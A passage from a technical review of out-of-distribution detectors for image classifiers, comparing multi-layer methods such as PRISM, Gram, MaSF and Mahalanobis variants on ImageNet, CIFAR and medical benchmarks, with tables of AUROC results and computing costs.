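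On ImageNet, even single-layer results differ between papers. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC for MDS of 55.4% on near-OOD data and 74.3% on far-OOD data, while Krumpl and colleagues' results average 76.5% and 93.7%. Both groups used a ResNet-50, but Krumpl and colleagues used one trained with a newer recipe. Using the highest class probability as the score worked slightly worse on that version, with AUROC on far-OOD data falling from 85.2% to 81.5%. So how a network was trained can matter more than the choice between one layer and several, and can reverse the ranking of two detectors.

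The medical results are easier to reconcile, because *OpenMIBOOD*, the benchmark that supplies the medical tasks, gives MDS an average near-OOD AUROC of 78.6%, and Krumpl and colleagues' figures give the same average. The benchmark's best detector without weights fitted on outliers was ViM, which combines the last hidden layer with the class scores and reached 80.7%. PRISM's 87.2% is 6.5 points higher, a smaller lead than it has over MDS++. *OpenMIBOOD* did not test Gram or PRISM, so it provides no independent check on either.

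The class probability is so weak on medical images partly because the surgical classifier tends to label unfamiliar instruments as graspers, a tool it was trained on. On one near-OOD set, its average confidence in that label was 94%, compared with 79% when it predicted the same label for ID frames. A detector that uses low confidence to identify outliers will therefore rank many of them as especially normal.

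### New classes or new appearance?

Multi-layer detectors may do well mainly because many outliers look different, not because they show something new. One way to check is to use outliers from the same collection as the ID data, which should have similar image quality and style. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share a source, and SSB-Hard takes its classes from the larger collection to which ImageNet's thousand classes belong. Krumpl and colleagues measured these AUROCs:

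| ID data | Outliers | Highest class probability | MDS++ | Gram | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 87.3% | 82.7% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 71.7% | 73.5% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet | SSB-Hard | 68.3% | 75.4% | 68.2% | 68.8% |
| Average | | 78.0% | 78.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% |

On average, the two multi-layer detectors do slightly worse than the other two. Haroush and colleagues found the same weakness in MaSF. Even with extra weight on the last layer, MaSF's best average detection rate on the two CIFAR tests was 23.2%, compared with 27.6% when the highest class probability was used as the score.

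The advantage over the class probability can be very large when the outliers look clearly different from the training images. On Haroush and colleagues' CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the class probability detected 11.4% of line drawings from the Quick Draw collection, while Gram and MaSF detected all of them. On ImageNet, PRISM's AUROC for textures was 97.8%, compared with 77.3% for the class probability.

SSB-Hard probably understates every detector's performance, because some of its images arguably belong to ImageNet classes. Krumpl and colleagues found a cruise liner that looks like ImageNet's ocean liners, and a picture labelled "black olives" that shows a pizza. Such images don't explain why PRISM trails MDS++, because they lower the results of both.

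Results on the medical benchmark also suggest that MDSEns relies on appearance. On tissue slides, its AUROC was 99.2% for slides that differed from the ID data mainly in the scanner, but 91.8% for the near-OOD slides, most of which show other types of cancer. MDS scored 58.6% and 63.2%, respectively. *OpenMIBOOD* also examines two near-OOD groups separately. MDSEns separated one from the ID data almost perfectly, but that group came from a different species, scanner and institution. It did much worse on the other group, which came from the same scanner and institution as the ID data and differed mainly in cell type.

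MDSEns fits its weights on outliers, so part of this pattern could come from the fitting. PRISM's strong results on the same tasks show that a detector can exploit the early layers using ID data alone. However, Krumpl and colleagues do not separate the groups of slides in this way, so PRISM's large advantage on medical tasks may also reflect differences between scanners and hospitals.

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) assembled 31,807 images from 637 classes to study new classes with as little change in appearance as possible. They took the images from ImageNet's larger parent collection and removed classes that overlap with ImageNet's standard 1,000. They also excluded all living things, because the collection's category tree is inconsistent for them, and spent about 26 hours checking the rest by hand.

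Yang and colleagues then compared these images of new classes with the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. They sorted each set into 100 groups by distance to the closest ImageNet image, as measured by a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. At similar distances, the newer detectors detected the renditions more easily than the new classes. These detectors responded strongly to changes of appearance even when applied to untrained networks. On the new classes, they were barely better than the highest class probability.

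All nine detectors in that study use the class scores or the last hidden layer, so a detector can be sensitive to appearance without using early layers. The study can't show whether adding early layers increases this sensitivity. The results on outliers from the same collection suggest that it often does, at least relative to the detector's ability to spot new classes.

### Computing cost

Haroush and colleagues timed three scores, each computed at every convolutional layer of MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones. The network had 1,000 classes and processed one image at a time, which took 12.4 milliseconds without the scores.

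| Layer score | Added time | Relative to the network |
|---|---|---|
| MaSF | 11.6 ms | 0.9 times |
| Mahalanobis distance | 28.7 ms | 2.3 times |
| Gram deviations, ten orders | 393.6 ms | 31.6 times |

The MaSF time excludes looking up the p-values, and the Mahalanobis time excludes Lee and colleagues' input nudge, which needs a backward pass and another forward pass through the network. Keeping a random tenth of MaSF's channels barely affects detection and would in theory cut its computing time tenfold.

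PRISM adds less than 1% to the running time of a ResNet-50, mainly because it reads four layers instead of about fifty and pools each one first. Projecting the joined vector onto 512 directions takes about 2 million multiplications, and comparing the result with 1,000 class means takes about half a million more, while the network itself takes roughly 4 billion.

These timings come from different networks, batch sizes and code, so they don't show that PRISM is a hundred times faster than MaSF. Much of the difference would disappear if both methods used the same number of layers. At MaSF's average of 0.22 milliseconds per layer, four layers would add only about 7% to MobileNet-V2's time. Gram would still be slow, because four layers at 7.6 milliseconds each would take more than twice as long as the network itself.

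### What changes when only the combining rule changes?

The benchmarks above compare complete detectors. PRISM and Gram, for example, use different layers, pooling and layer scores as well as different combining rules, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how much the combining rule matters. Experiments that hold the layer score fixed measure the rule's effect better. In Krumpl and colleagues' test, modelling the joined vector instead of scoring each layer separately raised AUROC by 2.7 points, which is less than PRISM's lead over most other detectors.

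Haroush and colleagues compared learned weights with p-values while keeping almost everything else the same. Both detectors used Mahalanobis distances, but one combined them with weights tuned on adversarial images and the other with Fisher's rule. Their averages over the 18 tests were similar, but individual results differed widely. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet, the learned weights detected 66.5% of house numbers and Fisher's rule detected 22.9%. On the same network, the learned weights detected 38.4% of LSUN scenes and Fisher's rule detected 90.1%.

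Fisher's rule did better than learned weights in 11 tests, worse in six and equally well in one. The comparison isn't like for like, because only the version with learned weights perturbed its inputs. That version's results also seem unstable. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lee and colleagues' detector has detection rates of 41.9% and 56.6% on the same two CIFAR-100 tests.

The combining rule can matter much more on text encoders, where combining Mahalanobis distances with a plain mean and with an isolation forest gave results 20 points apart. These rankings may not hold for the activations of language models that generate text, because they come from encoders that classify text and from three image benchmarks.
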